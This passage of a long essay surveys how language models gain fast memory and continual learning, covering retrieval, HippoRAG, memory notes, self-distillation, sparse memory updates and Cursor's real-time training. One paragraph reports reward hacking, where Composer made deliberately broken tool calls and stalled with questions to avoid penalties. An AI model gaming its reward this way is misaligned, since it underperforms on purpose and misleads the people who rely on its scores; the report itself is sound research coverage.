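Retrieval avoids filling the window by bringing in only what a question seems to need. The usual design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has three stages:

1. **Indexing.** A program divides documents into passages. An encoder network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages with similar meanings.
2. **Search.** The program encodes the question in the same way and ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to it.
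3. **Insertion.** The program places the text of the best few passages in the context window, and the model reads them along with the question.

Retrieval can store information after one exposure, because a new document becomes available as soon as the program has indexed it. Retrieval also resembles recall from a partial cue. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) points out that RAG is equivalent to a Hopfield network that keeps only the best few matches, and so is close to existing models of retrieval in the hippocampus. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's weights to the neocortex, retrieval to the hippocampus, and the memory that an agent uses to plan and track its work to the prefrontal cortex, which controls planning in people.

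The resemblance is weaker when the answer depends on more than one document. Suppose someone asks for a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease. One passage says Professor Thomas teaches at Stanford, and another says Thomas studies Alzheimer's. Thousands of others mention Stanford or Alzheimer's. Since the encoder processes each passage separately, neither passage about Thomas is an especially good match for the question.

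*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a system modelled on the theory that the hippocampus holds an index of memories stored in the neocortex. During indexing, a language model extracts short statements from each passage, such as "Thomas, works at, Stanford". The names and concepts become points in a graph, and the statements become links between them. An encoder adds links between phrases with nearly the same meaning. The graph is the artificial hippocampus, and the system can take in new documents by adding to it without changing the language model.

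To answer the question, the language model picks out "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", and the system finds those points in the graph. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank then spreads probability from them along the links. Suppose each starts with a probability of ½, Stanford links to three professors, and Alzheimer's links to three researchers. After one step, Thomas, who is linked to both, receives ⅙ from each, or ⅓ in total, while everyone else receives ⅙. The algorithm repeats this step, each time with some chance of returning to the starting points. It then ranks each passage by the probabilities of the names and concepts it contains. Query terms found in fewer passages count for more.

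Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compare the distinct phrases in the graph to pattern separation, and the spread along its links to pattern completion. They measured how many of the passages needed to answer a question were among the first five results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining passages, HippoRAG found 89.1% of the needed passages, compared with 68.2% for the same encoder without the graph. The gain was much smaller on another question set, MuSiQue (51.9% against 49.2%), and HippoRAG did slightly worse on HotpotQA, which depends less on combining passages. The researchers attribute part of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA to its focus on named people and things, which suits the graph.

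### What the links add

A better encoder removed much of HippoRAG's advantage. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) retested HippoRAG against a strong 7-billion-parameter encoder, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model writing the answers. The graph still helped on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it lowered scores on simple questions and on questions about whole novels, because reducing a passage to names and short statements lost too much of its context.

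They therefore built HippoRAG 2, which adds the full passages to the graph, matches the whole question against the extracted statements, and has a language model discard the irrelevant ones. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The average covers all the questions in seven sets, including three not shown separately.

| Method | Simple questions (NaturalQuestions) | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Novels (NarrativeQA) | Average |
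|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 54.9 | 26.1 | 42.8 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Encoder alone | 61.9 | 45.7 | 61.5 | 25.7 | 57.0 |
| HippoRAG | 55.3 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 16.3 | 53.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.3 | 48.6 | 71.0 | 25.9 | 59.8 |

Ordinary retrieval accounts for most of the gain over having the model answer from its own knowledge. The links in HippoRAG 2 add 2.8 points on average, mainly on questions that require combining several facts. The system still does badly on novels, where a reader has to follow characters and events over hundreds of pages.

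Links can also bring in irrelevant material. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodaRAG*, object that HippoRAG uses its graph mainly to score passages and does not assemble them into a chain of evidence. Their system, which they base on CLS theory, merges different names for the same thing, follows several types of link, and removes associations that do not help with the question. They report recall 7 to 10 percentage points higher than HippoRAG 2 on a benchmark designed for such graphs. The answers were also usually more accurate, though HippoRAG 2 remained better at summarising medical material (77.7% against 73.1%). A memory with more links can connect more facts, but it also needs a way to suppress the wrong ones. Overlap creates much the same trade-off in a neural network.

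### Knowledge a model has but cannot use

The usual argument for a fast store is that it protects old knowledge from new learning. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, 2025) gives a different reason for having one, which would apply even if networks never forgot.

The term comes from experiments on rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, so they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Damage to the hippocampus impairs this kind of learning in some experiments but not in others.

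Lampinen and colleagues tested whether transformers can do the same. They trained small models from scratch on invented relations among 1,000 entities. The models saw most relations in both directions, such as "X contains Y" and "Y is a subset of X", but saw 200 in only one. In a second test, the models learned codebooks that replaced each of 40 symbols with another. The training data listed some replacements in a codebook's definition but never used them to encode a message.

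The models could repeat the relations and definitions they had learned. They could also reverse a relation or use a codebook when the relevant text was in the context window. But they scored close to zero when they had to rely on their weights to reverse one of the 200 relations or use one of the unpractised replacements.

The researchers then gave other models a memory of past training examples. For each question, the program placed at least one relevant example in the context, usually among irrelevant ones. These models did very well on both tests. Providing only irrelevant examples or training on more text at each step made little difference, so the benefit came from having a relevant example in the context.

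An office assistant trained on the fact that code 417 belongs to a supplier called Hartley may fail to say which code belongs to Hartley, though it could easily answer with the original message in its context. Park used this weakness to argue that a language model's knowledge is unlike human factual memory. The experiments suggest that a store of past episodes can supply much of the missing flexibility if the system retrieves the right episode.

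Lampinen and colleagues used "oracle" retrieval, in which the relevant episode is identified in advance. A real system has to find that episode using a question that may look quite different from it. The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When the researchers removed the training documents that showed a relation in both directions, the score on reversals dropped to about 12%, even with perfect retrieval. A similar change reduced the codebook score to about 6%.

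Instead of relying on retrieval, a developer can add reversed statements and other consequences to the training data, as O'Neill and colleagues did with their varied examples. But the developer then has to guess which uses will matter later, whereas a model can retrieve a stored episode when a question arises.

### One note, from writing to use

Memory tools let the model write the store itself. The manual for Claude Code describes how this works, and one of its examples is a user who asks the model to remember that a project's tests need Redis, a database program, running on the same computer. From Anthropic's description, such a note could take the following route:

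1. The model writes the note to a folder that belongs to the project. It can also save a note without being asked if the information seems likely to be useful in a later conversation.
2. It may put the details in a file on one topic, such as debugging, and keep only a short entry in the folder's index.
3. At the start of the next session, Claude Code loads the beginning of the index into the context window but leaves the topic files on disk.
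4. When the tests fail, the model can see from the index that it has notes on debugging. It opens the file, and the text enters the context window.
5. If the project later stops using Redis, the model or the user can edit or delete the note, which is ordinary text.

The index works like a set of keys and the topic files like values. Attention compares a query with every key automatically, but here the model has to choose which files to open and may miss a relevant one. The model may also never write the note, or the note's entry may lie beyond the part of the index that Claude Code loads. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one. The notes stay on one computer, so a colleague working on the same project elsewhere cannot use them.

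Notes also matter within a long session. When the conversation no longer fits in the window, Claude Code replaces it with a structured summary, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then rereads several files and reloads the project's main instruction file from disk. An instruction the user gave only in conversation can disappear at this point, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting instructions in that file.

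Developers can give their own agents a similar memory with Anthropic's memory tool. With this tool, Claude checks its memory folder before starting a task and reads files as it needs them, which leaves more of the context window free for the work.

### Tidying the notes

A memory store that only grows becomes less useful. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a page of instructions for developers, says that over many sessions a store collects duplicates, contradictions and out-of-date entries. A "dream" is a separate job in which Claude reads the store along with records of past sessions and writes a new version. It merges duplicates, replaces old values with the latest ones, and adds patterns it finds in the records. The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can reject the result.

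Anthropic introduced the feature as a research preview in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that dreams can run on a schedule and draw on the work of many agents, so they can detect a mistake that several agents keep making or a preference that a team shares. At least for agents that share a store, this addresses one of the clerk's problems, that copies of a model do not learn from one another's corrections.

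Because a dream goes back over the records of past sessions, it can also save something that seemed unimportant at the time, which answers part of Park's objection to retrieval. But a dream produces only text, whereas in CLS theory, replay during sleep changes the connections in the neocortex.

The evidence that these products work comes mainly from customers. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, told Anthropic that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its tests when they used dreaming. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so the agents must have completed fewer than 17% of the tasks before. The gain may therefore come from overcoming a few recurring obstacles, and Anthropic says the agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools, among other things. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, another customer says that remembering common problems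 between sessions made checking documents 30% faster. Both reports appear in Anthropic's marketing, and neither describes a controlled comparison.

Users also report that saved notes can get in the way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that ChatGPT saved many irrelevant memories when the feature was new. It also reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, treats any note at the start of its context as important and brings it up where it does not belong, while Claude ignored the same note. These are one user's observations, but they show that a model needs to judge when a memory applies as well as what it contains.

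### How close this comes to a hippocampus

| Function of the hippocampus | Context window | Retrieval | Model's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores an event after one exposure | Yes, until the session ends or a summary replaces the text | Yes, once a program has indexed it | Yes, if the model writes it down |
| Keeps similar events apart | Separate keys, though similar text competes for attention | Separate passages, though similar ones compete in the search | Separate entries, which tidying may merge |
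| Recalls the whole from a part | Compares the cue with everything in the window | Finds passages that resemble the question; links extend the reach | Depends on the model opening the right file |
| Influences what lasts | Keeps everything until space runs out | Depends on what people or programs put in the store | The model selects when writing and when tidying |
| Trains a slower learner | No | No | No |

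Premise 3 is therefore wrong if it means that language models have no fast memory. Artificial fast memory is better than the hippocampus in one respect, because a saved document does not fade and a search can return it word for word. It is less reliable at selecting what to keep and detecting when an old event is relevant.

The last row shows the clearest difference. The weights could be trained on saved conversations and notes, but the products described here do not do this. Whether that matters depends on whether rereading can replace what a person gains from experience.

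### Whether notes can be enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context windows, retrieval and memory tools can serve as a fast memory for most practical purposes. After each task, a model would write a few short memories to keep in every context, and detailed documentation to look up when needed. In the essay's example, a model with a million-token window reserves half of it for the current task. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories and the model does ten tasks a day, the other half lasts 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it would last 500 days. By then the developer will have released a new model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and may have a larger window.

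The numbers are only an illustration. Under the earlier assumptions, the keys and values for half a million tokens of memories would also take up about 164 gigabytes. But a firm can keep most details in files, so it might never need to fill the context window.

The essay compares this with human memory, where people can hold only a few items in mind at once and so have to move what they learn into long-term memory. A model that can hold several books' worth of text, and read a file about as quickly as a person recalls an event, may have less need for that transfer. The essay attributes the faults of present systems to models being poor at writing and using notes. Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out what information a fresh copy of itself would lack. The essay proposes rewarding a model during training when its notes help later copies on similar tasks and do not distract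 them on unrelated ones. It presents this scheme as a sketch and reports no test of it.

Critics reply that some of what people learn does not fit into notes. H.M. learned to trace a star in a mirror without remembering that he had practised, so he could not have written useful instructions for himself. Much professional skill is also hard to write down. A programmer who has seen many attempts fail goes straight to the approach that works, and may not be able to say why. Lampinen and colleagues found some evidence of this limit when they trained agents to find objects in simulated mazes. Retrieving an earlier trip through the maze helped an agent reach an object it had passed but never had to find. But the agents still did much worse than on familiar goals, perhaps because they had to turn a memory into a long series of actions.

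A store can hold worked examples and programs as well as descriptions, which weakens this objection. A model may pick up a pattern that nobody has put into words by studying the examples, and it can run the programs to carry out a task. Both help most when the next case resembles an old one.

The objection is stronger for large bodies of connected knowledge, such as the linear algebra textbook, which a model with fixed weights would have to interpret again each time. Retrieval makes such knowledge harder to use because it supplies a few passages at a time, and HippoRAG 2's low scores on novels show how much can be lost. More capable models may do better, but they would still have to spend part of each session working out what an experienced person already understands.

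*Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts part of this. It distinguishes having the right information, which notes can provide, from becoming more intelligent, which in its scheme happens only when the developer releases the next model. It suggests that most jobs probably don't need more than that. It argues that notes would fail only if a job produced new information that had to stay in the context window faster than windows grow and models learn to compress.

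Dorovatas and colleagues think frozen weights will be a handicap in any case. A store of separate items either grows without limit or loses important details through compression, and a fixed model cannot adjust when the work changes fundamentally. They would keep the fast memory but also use it to make occasional, careful updates to the weights, so that the model gradually gets better at the work and needs to look up less.

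## Moving experience from context into the weights

The simplest way to add the missing consolidation step to a language model would be to train its weights on the text of its notes. But a model trained this way can learn a sentence without learning what follows from it, as O'Neill and colleagues found with their invented facts.

### Teaching a model to do without its notes

Context distillation, which O'Neill and colleagues also tried, uses a model's ability to apply notes in its context window. The teacher is the model with the notes, and the student is the same model without them. The developer trains the student to match the teacher's outputs and can then remove the notes.

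Suppose the clerk's notes say that payments above £10,000 need two signatures, and a payment of £12,000 arrives with one. With the note, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to holding the payment and 0.1 to making it. Without the note, it gives 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence between teacher and student is

0.9·log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

If training raises the student's probability of holding the payment to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The developer repeats this with many questions so that the student learns to apply the rule in different situations.

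In early versions of the method, from 2022, the extra context was usually a fixed set of examples or guidelines, and the student trained on answers that the teacher had written. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the student write the answers instead. Shenfeld had also co-written *RL's Razor*, which found that models forget less when they train on their own outputs. The new method works as follows:

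1. The student answers a question without help.
2. The teacher, which has an expert's answer to the same question in its context, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights follow the student's as a running average, so the teacher changes too, but more slowly.

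This method is closely related to reinforcement learning. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. In the payment example, the reward is log(0.9/0.2) = 1.5 for holding the payment and log(0.1/0.8) = −2.1 for making it. The expert's answer therefore replaces a separate scoring system, which makes the method useful for work that no program can check. The equivalence is exact for one version of the KL divergence, although the researchers got better results with the other.

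### What self-distillation achieved

The method depends on a good teacher. On a test of choosing software tools, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them when it acted as the teacher, with an expert's answer in its context. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in every one, so the teacher was not just copying the expert's answer.

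They then taught one model three skills in turn: using tools, answering science questions and answering medical questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's score on each skill fell once training moved to the next, but with self-distillation it learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones.

Another test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training. Some questions were directly about the articles, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

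| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation almost matched having the article in context. O'Neill and colleagues got much worse results from distillation, but they taught facts one at a time, and most of those facts contradicted what the model knew. The disaster articles were a single collection of new material consistent with what the model already knew. The clerk's corrections would arrive one at a time, like O'Neill and colleagues' facts.

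Self-distillation also needs a capable model. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It took about four times as long as fine-tuning. Models still lost some older abilities, and the method struggled to make large changes, such as teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that had not done it before. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, points out that the method treats the teacher's output as the full target at every step, when a learner might do better to move only part of the way toward it.

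Shenfeld and colleagues used training data from experts and leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work. Related methods come closer to what the clerk would need because the teacher's extra context can also be feedback given after the student's attempt (*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026). A correction such as "this needed a second signature" could serve as training material.

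A model can also learn where to store new material. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a Qwen2.5 model to read a passage and list up to ten of its own layers to update. During training, the program tried ten lists for each passage and kept the update that scored best on questions about the new passage, after subtracting a penalty for forgetting earlier passages. The resulting model learned and remembered more than a model fine-tuned on the passages in sequence.

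The chosen layers tended to have high Fisher information, the measure EWC uses to identify which weights to protect from change. The two methods are therefore based on nearly opposite assumptions about where new knowledge should go, though they do not strictly conflict, since EWC works on single weights and this method works on whole layers.

### Updating only the slots a fact uses

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting by changing very few weights. They used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward layers. The memory layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys and combines the values of the best matches, much as attention does. Unlike the keys and values in attention, these are weights,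 so they last after the session ends.

Each token uses 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. Some of those slots help with grammar or other general tasks, and changing them would do widespread damage. The program therefore scores each slot with a formula borrowed from document search:

score = (share of the new material's lookups that use the slot) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

Here B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary training text, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches. Suppose one slot receives 0.5% of the lookups for a new fact and is used in nine of the batches. Its score is 0.005 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.023. Another slot receives 2% of the lookups but is used in all 1,000 batches, so its score is zero. The program updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the main experiment.

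The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using several wordings of each fact, and tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. In 1991, French had reduced overlap by making each item depend on a few hidden units, but the small networks soon ran out of capacity, and a model with a million slots has far more.

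Sparse updates caused less forgetting partly because they used a different training algorithm. When all the methods used the same algorithm, the gap was smaller but still there. The facts also came from real trivia questions, some of which the model could already answer, so they were probably easier to learn than invented facts that contradict its training.

Most existing models have no memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues added one to an already trained Qwen2.5 model with 500 million weights and reported that it learned new facts with little forgetting. Neither team tested whether a model could learn skills this way. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already handles facts well, and that the larger goal is a model that gets better at work such as programming, where it is hard to know what to retrieve.

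### Leaving part of the learning in the prompt

Consolidation need not move everything into the weights. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) divide learning between the weights and a set of prompts in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference. Reinforcement learning changes the weights slowly, while a program called GEPA rewrites the prompts quickly. The paper cites CLS theory as one origin of the idea.

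In each cycle, the model first attempts some tasks. A second language model reads the attempts, including any error messages, and proposes better prompts. GEPA keeps several prompts that do well on different kinds of problem. The model then trains with those prompts for six steps of reinforcement learning before the next cycle.

The prompts can improve sooner because text carries more information than a score. In one task, the model had to find a path between two points in a graph. Reinforcement learning alone made little progress for about 250 steps because nearly every attempt earned a reward of zero. Written feedback could show where a path went wrong, and the combined method began to succeed after about 50 steps.

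Tiwari and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The combined method matched reinforcement learning's best result in a third of the steps on two of the three main tasks, and it was 1.4 times as fast on the other. It also changed the model's outputs less for the same score, with a KL divergence up to 70% lower.

The difference was clearest when the tasks changed. The researchers trained the model for 200 steps each on checking claims against several documents, predicting the output of computer code, and physics. Reinforcement learning alone raised the code score from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method raised it to 39.8%. In another test, a model first trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone then failed almost completely to learn claim checking, while one first trained with the combined method learned it about as well as the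 original model did.

However, much of what the system learned stayed outside the weights. On a hard version of the claim-checking task, the trained model scored 21.2% with its new prompt and 11.6% without it. The original model scored 10.6% with the new prompt. The researchers tried to move the prompts' contents into the weights with a simple form of distillation, but performance levelled off below that of the combined method. In mathematics, by contrast, almost all the improvement was in the weights.

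These results support pairing a fast learner with a slow one, as the original theory does, but they count against the idea that everything the fast learner stores must eventually move to the slow one. The system is closer here to multiple trace theory, in which the hippocampus keeps some details for life. For example, a firm could keep its payment rules in a prompt permanently and use training to improve the model's general skill at reading invoices.

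### Networks that change as they read

Some researchers have redesigned the network so that part of it learns during use. *Titans* (2025), from Google, combines attention over a short stretch of text with a small memory network that changes its own weights as text arrives. The size of each change depends on surprise, which the program measures by the gradient. If the memory already predicts the new material well, the error is small and the weights hardly change. This conflicts with Park's requirement that a memory store experiences whether or not the system predicted them.

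Titans can store information from long texts without keeping every key and value, but it does not by itself solve the clerk's problem. *ATLAS* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of memory, says that once the memory has been cleared, normally no learning carries over to a new, independent context. It therefore uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training". *Titans Revisited* (2025), a study by other researchers, reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original Titans results difficult to reproduce.

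Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, generalise the idea to many speeds of learning. They describe a transformer as having only two speeds, with attention responding to every new token and the feed-forward layers fixed after training. Their model, Hope, adds layers that update at intervals in between. The faster layers adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slower ones keep information longer and can restore some of what the faster ones lose.

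The Google team trained versions of Hope with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. On a set of language and common-sense tests, the larger version averaged 58.0%, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard transformer of the same size. The transformer remained better at recalling details from short texts, scoring 67.3% to 41.9% in one test.

For continual learning, the team adapted existing Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters so that their feed-forward layers could update during use. In one experiment, the models studied Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, before translating from both into English. An ordinary model that relied on its context did much worse after studying both in sequence than when it studied each language separately. The version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary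 model's results from studying them separately.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, doubts that this is a breakthrough. In *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, Liu said that such systems are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still prepare the training material for them, whereas a human learner finds useful experiences and works out what problem they apply to. Liu added that a model with several learning systems is hard to control because it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

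The experiments mostly support Liu's description. They measure how well a model keeps and uses material that researchers selected, not whether it can learn a new skill on the job. But the models do forget less, which is progress on premise 1. Behrouz and colleagues say they model only the rapid stage of consolidation that follows an experience, and that the later stage, in which the brain replays memories, is at least as important. Behrouz told an investor that the work so far was probably not enough.

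### Eight methods under one protocol

Each of these papers tests its own method on its own tasks, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, tested eight methods on the same three kinds of change. It tested only two of those methods, a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning, on a fourth kind, in which an agent carried out chains of tasks. All the main comparisons used Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, though one of the agent tests used a version with 32 billion.

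The eight methods were GEPA, a method called ACE that maintains a written playbook, ordinary fine-tuning, two forms of reinforcement learning or preference training, two ways of compressing context, and a variant of self-distillation. In this variant, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, with no expert's answer in its context. This pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, so the variant's results are not a direct test of Shenfeld and colleagues' method.

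| Kind of change | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, then finance questions, then biology | The self-distillation variant finished at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA learned the most changed facts; reinforcement learning updated facts with less damage to others | The self-distillation variant's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
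| Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | The self-distillation variant reached about 62% on later years | Reinforcement learning and both prompt methods got worse on later years |
| Chains of tasks in an email program | ACE's playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success still fell towards zero as chains grew to ten steps |

No method did best on every task. The variant that resisted change was good at finding a weak pattern across several years of company reports, but bad at replacing an outdated fact. Reinforcement learning was good at replacing facts, but its reward was misleading when share prices moved for reasons unrelated to the reports.

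GEPA's failures show that a system can forget earlier tasks without any change to its weights. GEPA rewrites the prompt to improve the score on the current task. That score doesn't include performance on earlier tasks, so a rewrite can drop advice about them. The two-weight unit lost item A for the same reason. Keeping knowledge in text therefore prevents forgetting only if the system preserves the old text or keeps testing itself on old tasks.

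The study's ranking of the methods might change with a larger model, and the researchers warn against treating it as final. In the email tasks, fine-tuning also raised success on three-step chains from zero to 40%, but the model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts rather than from its own experience.

### Weight updates in real products

The clearest deployed example of training on use is Composer, Cursor's programming model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if no ability has become significantly worse.

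Cursor tested the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The updated model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. The gains are modest, but they come from changes to the weights of a widely used model.

The rewards were hard to get right. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

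Everyone who uses Composer gets the same updated weights. If thousands of programmers reject the same kind of mistake, the model can stop making it for all of them. But the clerk's rule about second signatures would be a tiny part of the data, and another firm might have a different limit. Shared weights cannot hold both rules unless something in the context identifies the firm. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

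Whether this is continual learning depends on what counts as part of the system. The improvement lasts and comes from experience after deployment, as the definition requires. But Cursor's engineers run the process, and the model does not decide what to learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions of a model from continual learning for a similar reason. Major releases can also start again from a general model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same general model it had used for Composer 2.

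Other products let customers adapt a model. According to Transformer, Google's Vertex AI service lets firms train LoRA adapters for Gemini. An adapter can hold one firm's ways of working, but the firm has to prepare the data and start the training. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added a continual-learning feature to its image-recognition software for factories, so that the software can adapt when production changes. That task is much narrower. None of these examples is a general assistant that learns from each user day by day by updating its weights.

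### Why most weights stay frozen

Some of the reasons are technical. Updates still damage older knowledge, especially when individual facts arrive in sequence. The training signal is also weak. Jackson and colleagues say their training is noisy and needs large batches of data before any progress is visible, even with billions of tokens from users. One clerk produces far less data than that. A user who stops complaining may be satisfied or may have given up, so a model that trains on the absence of complaints could learn the wrong lesson. Self-distillation gets more from each example, but someone still has to supply good examples.

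Other reasons would remain even if a model could learn perfectly, including the cost of serving many different models. Separate copies of a 140-gigabyte model for 1,000 clerks would need 140 terabytes. Adapters with 0.4% as many weights would need about 560 gigabytes in total. Adapters make personal weights much more affordable, though a company would still have to pay for training each one and load the right one for each request.

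Training shared weights on one firm's invoices also creates a privacy risk, because the model might reveal a supplier's details to someone else. The firm can delete a note, but it cannot isolate the effect of one invoice on billions of weights. Separate adapters would reduce this risk too, but the firms would then lose what they could learn from one another.

Transformer points out that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Even well-meaning users might gradually train away its original behaviour. A company can limit both risks by combining data from many people and screening it, which is easier in batches than after each conversation.

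Changing a model's weights after release also complicates safety testing, because developers test one particular set of weights beforehand. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after deployment. Cursor tests every new version, which is feasible for one shared model updated a few times a day. A company with a million personal versions would have to automate a million sets of tests or find a way to guarantee that the updates themselves were safe.

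The technical and practical reasons for caution about updating a model's weights overlap. People can hear a bad argument at work without absorbing it, and their employers don't retest them every day. If models could learn only what was worth learning, without changing anything else, companies would have less to fear from malicious users and would need fewer tests. Some of this caution therefore arguably reflects how unreliable the updates are.

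Still, frozen weights are poor evidence that a network cannot keep learning. A company with a perfect method might freeze its models anyway to save money and keep them predictable. Cursor's shared model shows that frequent updates can work when there is plenty of feedback. The failed updates in experiments are better evidence, because the researchers were trying to make the weights learn. The biggest remaining gap is in learning from one user, since no experiment or product described here has shown a general model absorbing a single person's corrections into its weights for months while keeping its other abilities.

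## What models achieve without lasting learning, and where the lack shows

Premise 4 is that a system without an equivalent of the brain's fast memory and consolidation cannot be generally intelligent. Since 2025, people have debated this mainly by asking whether an AI could do a whole job without learning as it works.

### Patel's argument from ordinary jobs

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did the most to popularise the argument. In a June 2025 essay, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" (Patel, 2025). He had spent more than 100 hours building tools from language models to help produce his podcast, and rated them 5 out of 10 at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He minded the low score less than having no way to raise it. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience. A model could pick up some of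 this within a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lost it all when the session ended.

He compared giving a model notes from earlier sessions to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt. The teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying for the first time. No beginner will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

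Patel put even odds on AI being able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028. He put the same odds on AI learning on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032. If progress stopped in 2025, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this would be pointless if models would soon learn such things on the job. He also described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. When an AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that, Patel answered that people are valuable because nobody has to build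 a training program for each small part of their work.

Suppose a program that recognises macrophages on one laboratory's slides costs £50,000 to build and saves the laboratory £2,000 a year. It would take 25 years to pay for itself. If 1,000 laboratories prepared their slides the same way and each saved the same amount, it would take less than two weeks. Patel accepts that companies should teach models common skills once, in training, but thinks most jobs also depend on many skills specific to one workplace.

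By August 2026, Patel had not changed his mind. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he wrote that AI could not do whole jobs as competently as people if it could only pass notes from one session to the next, and he treated continual learning as a future development.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned the saxophone comparison. A model can read far longer notes than a student can, write programs for parts of the work, and start every attempt from exactly the same state. Mowshowitz thought that, with enough work, one could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He also thought that putting a collection of Patel's edits in the context might be enough to convey Patel's writing style.

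Patel's experience with his tools was not a controlled test, so it is weak evidence about what models can do with good notes. His comparison is more persuasive for skills that nobody can put into words or code.

### Forecasts from people who expected less trouble

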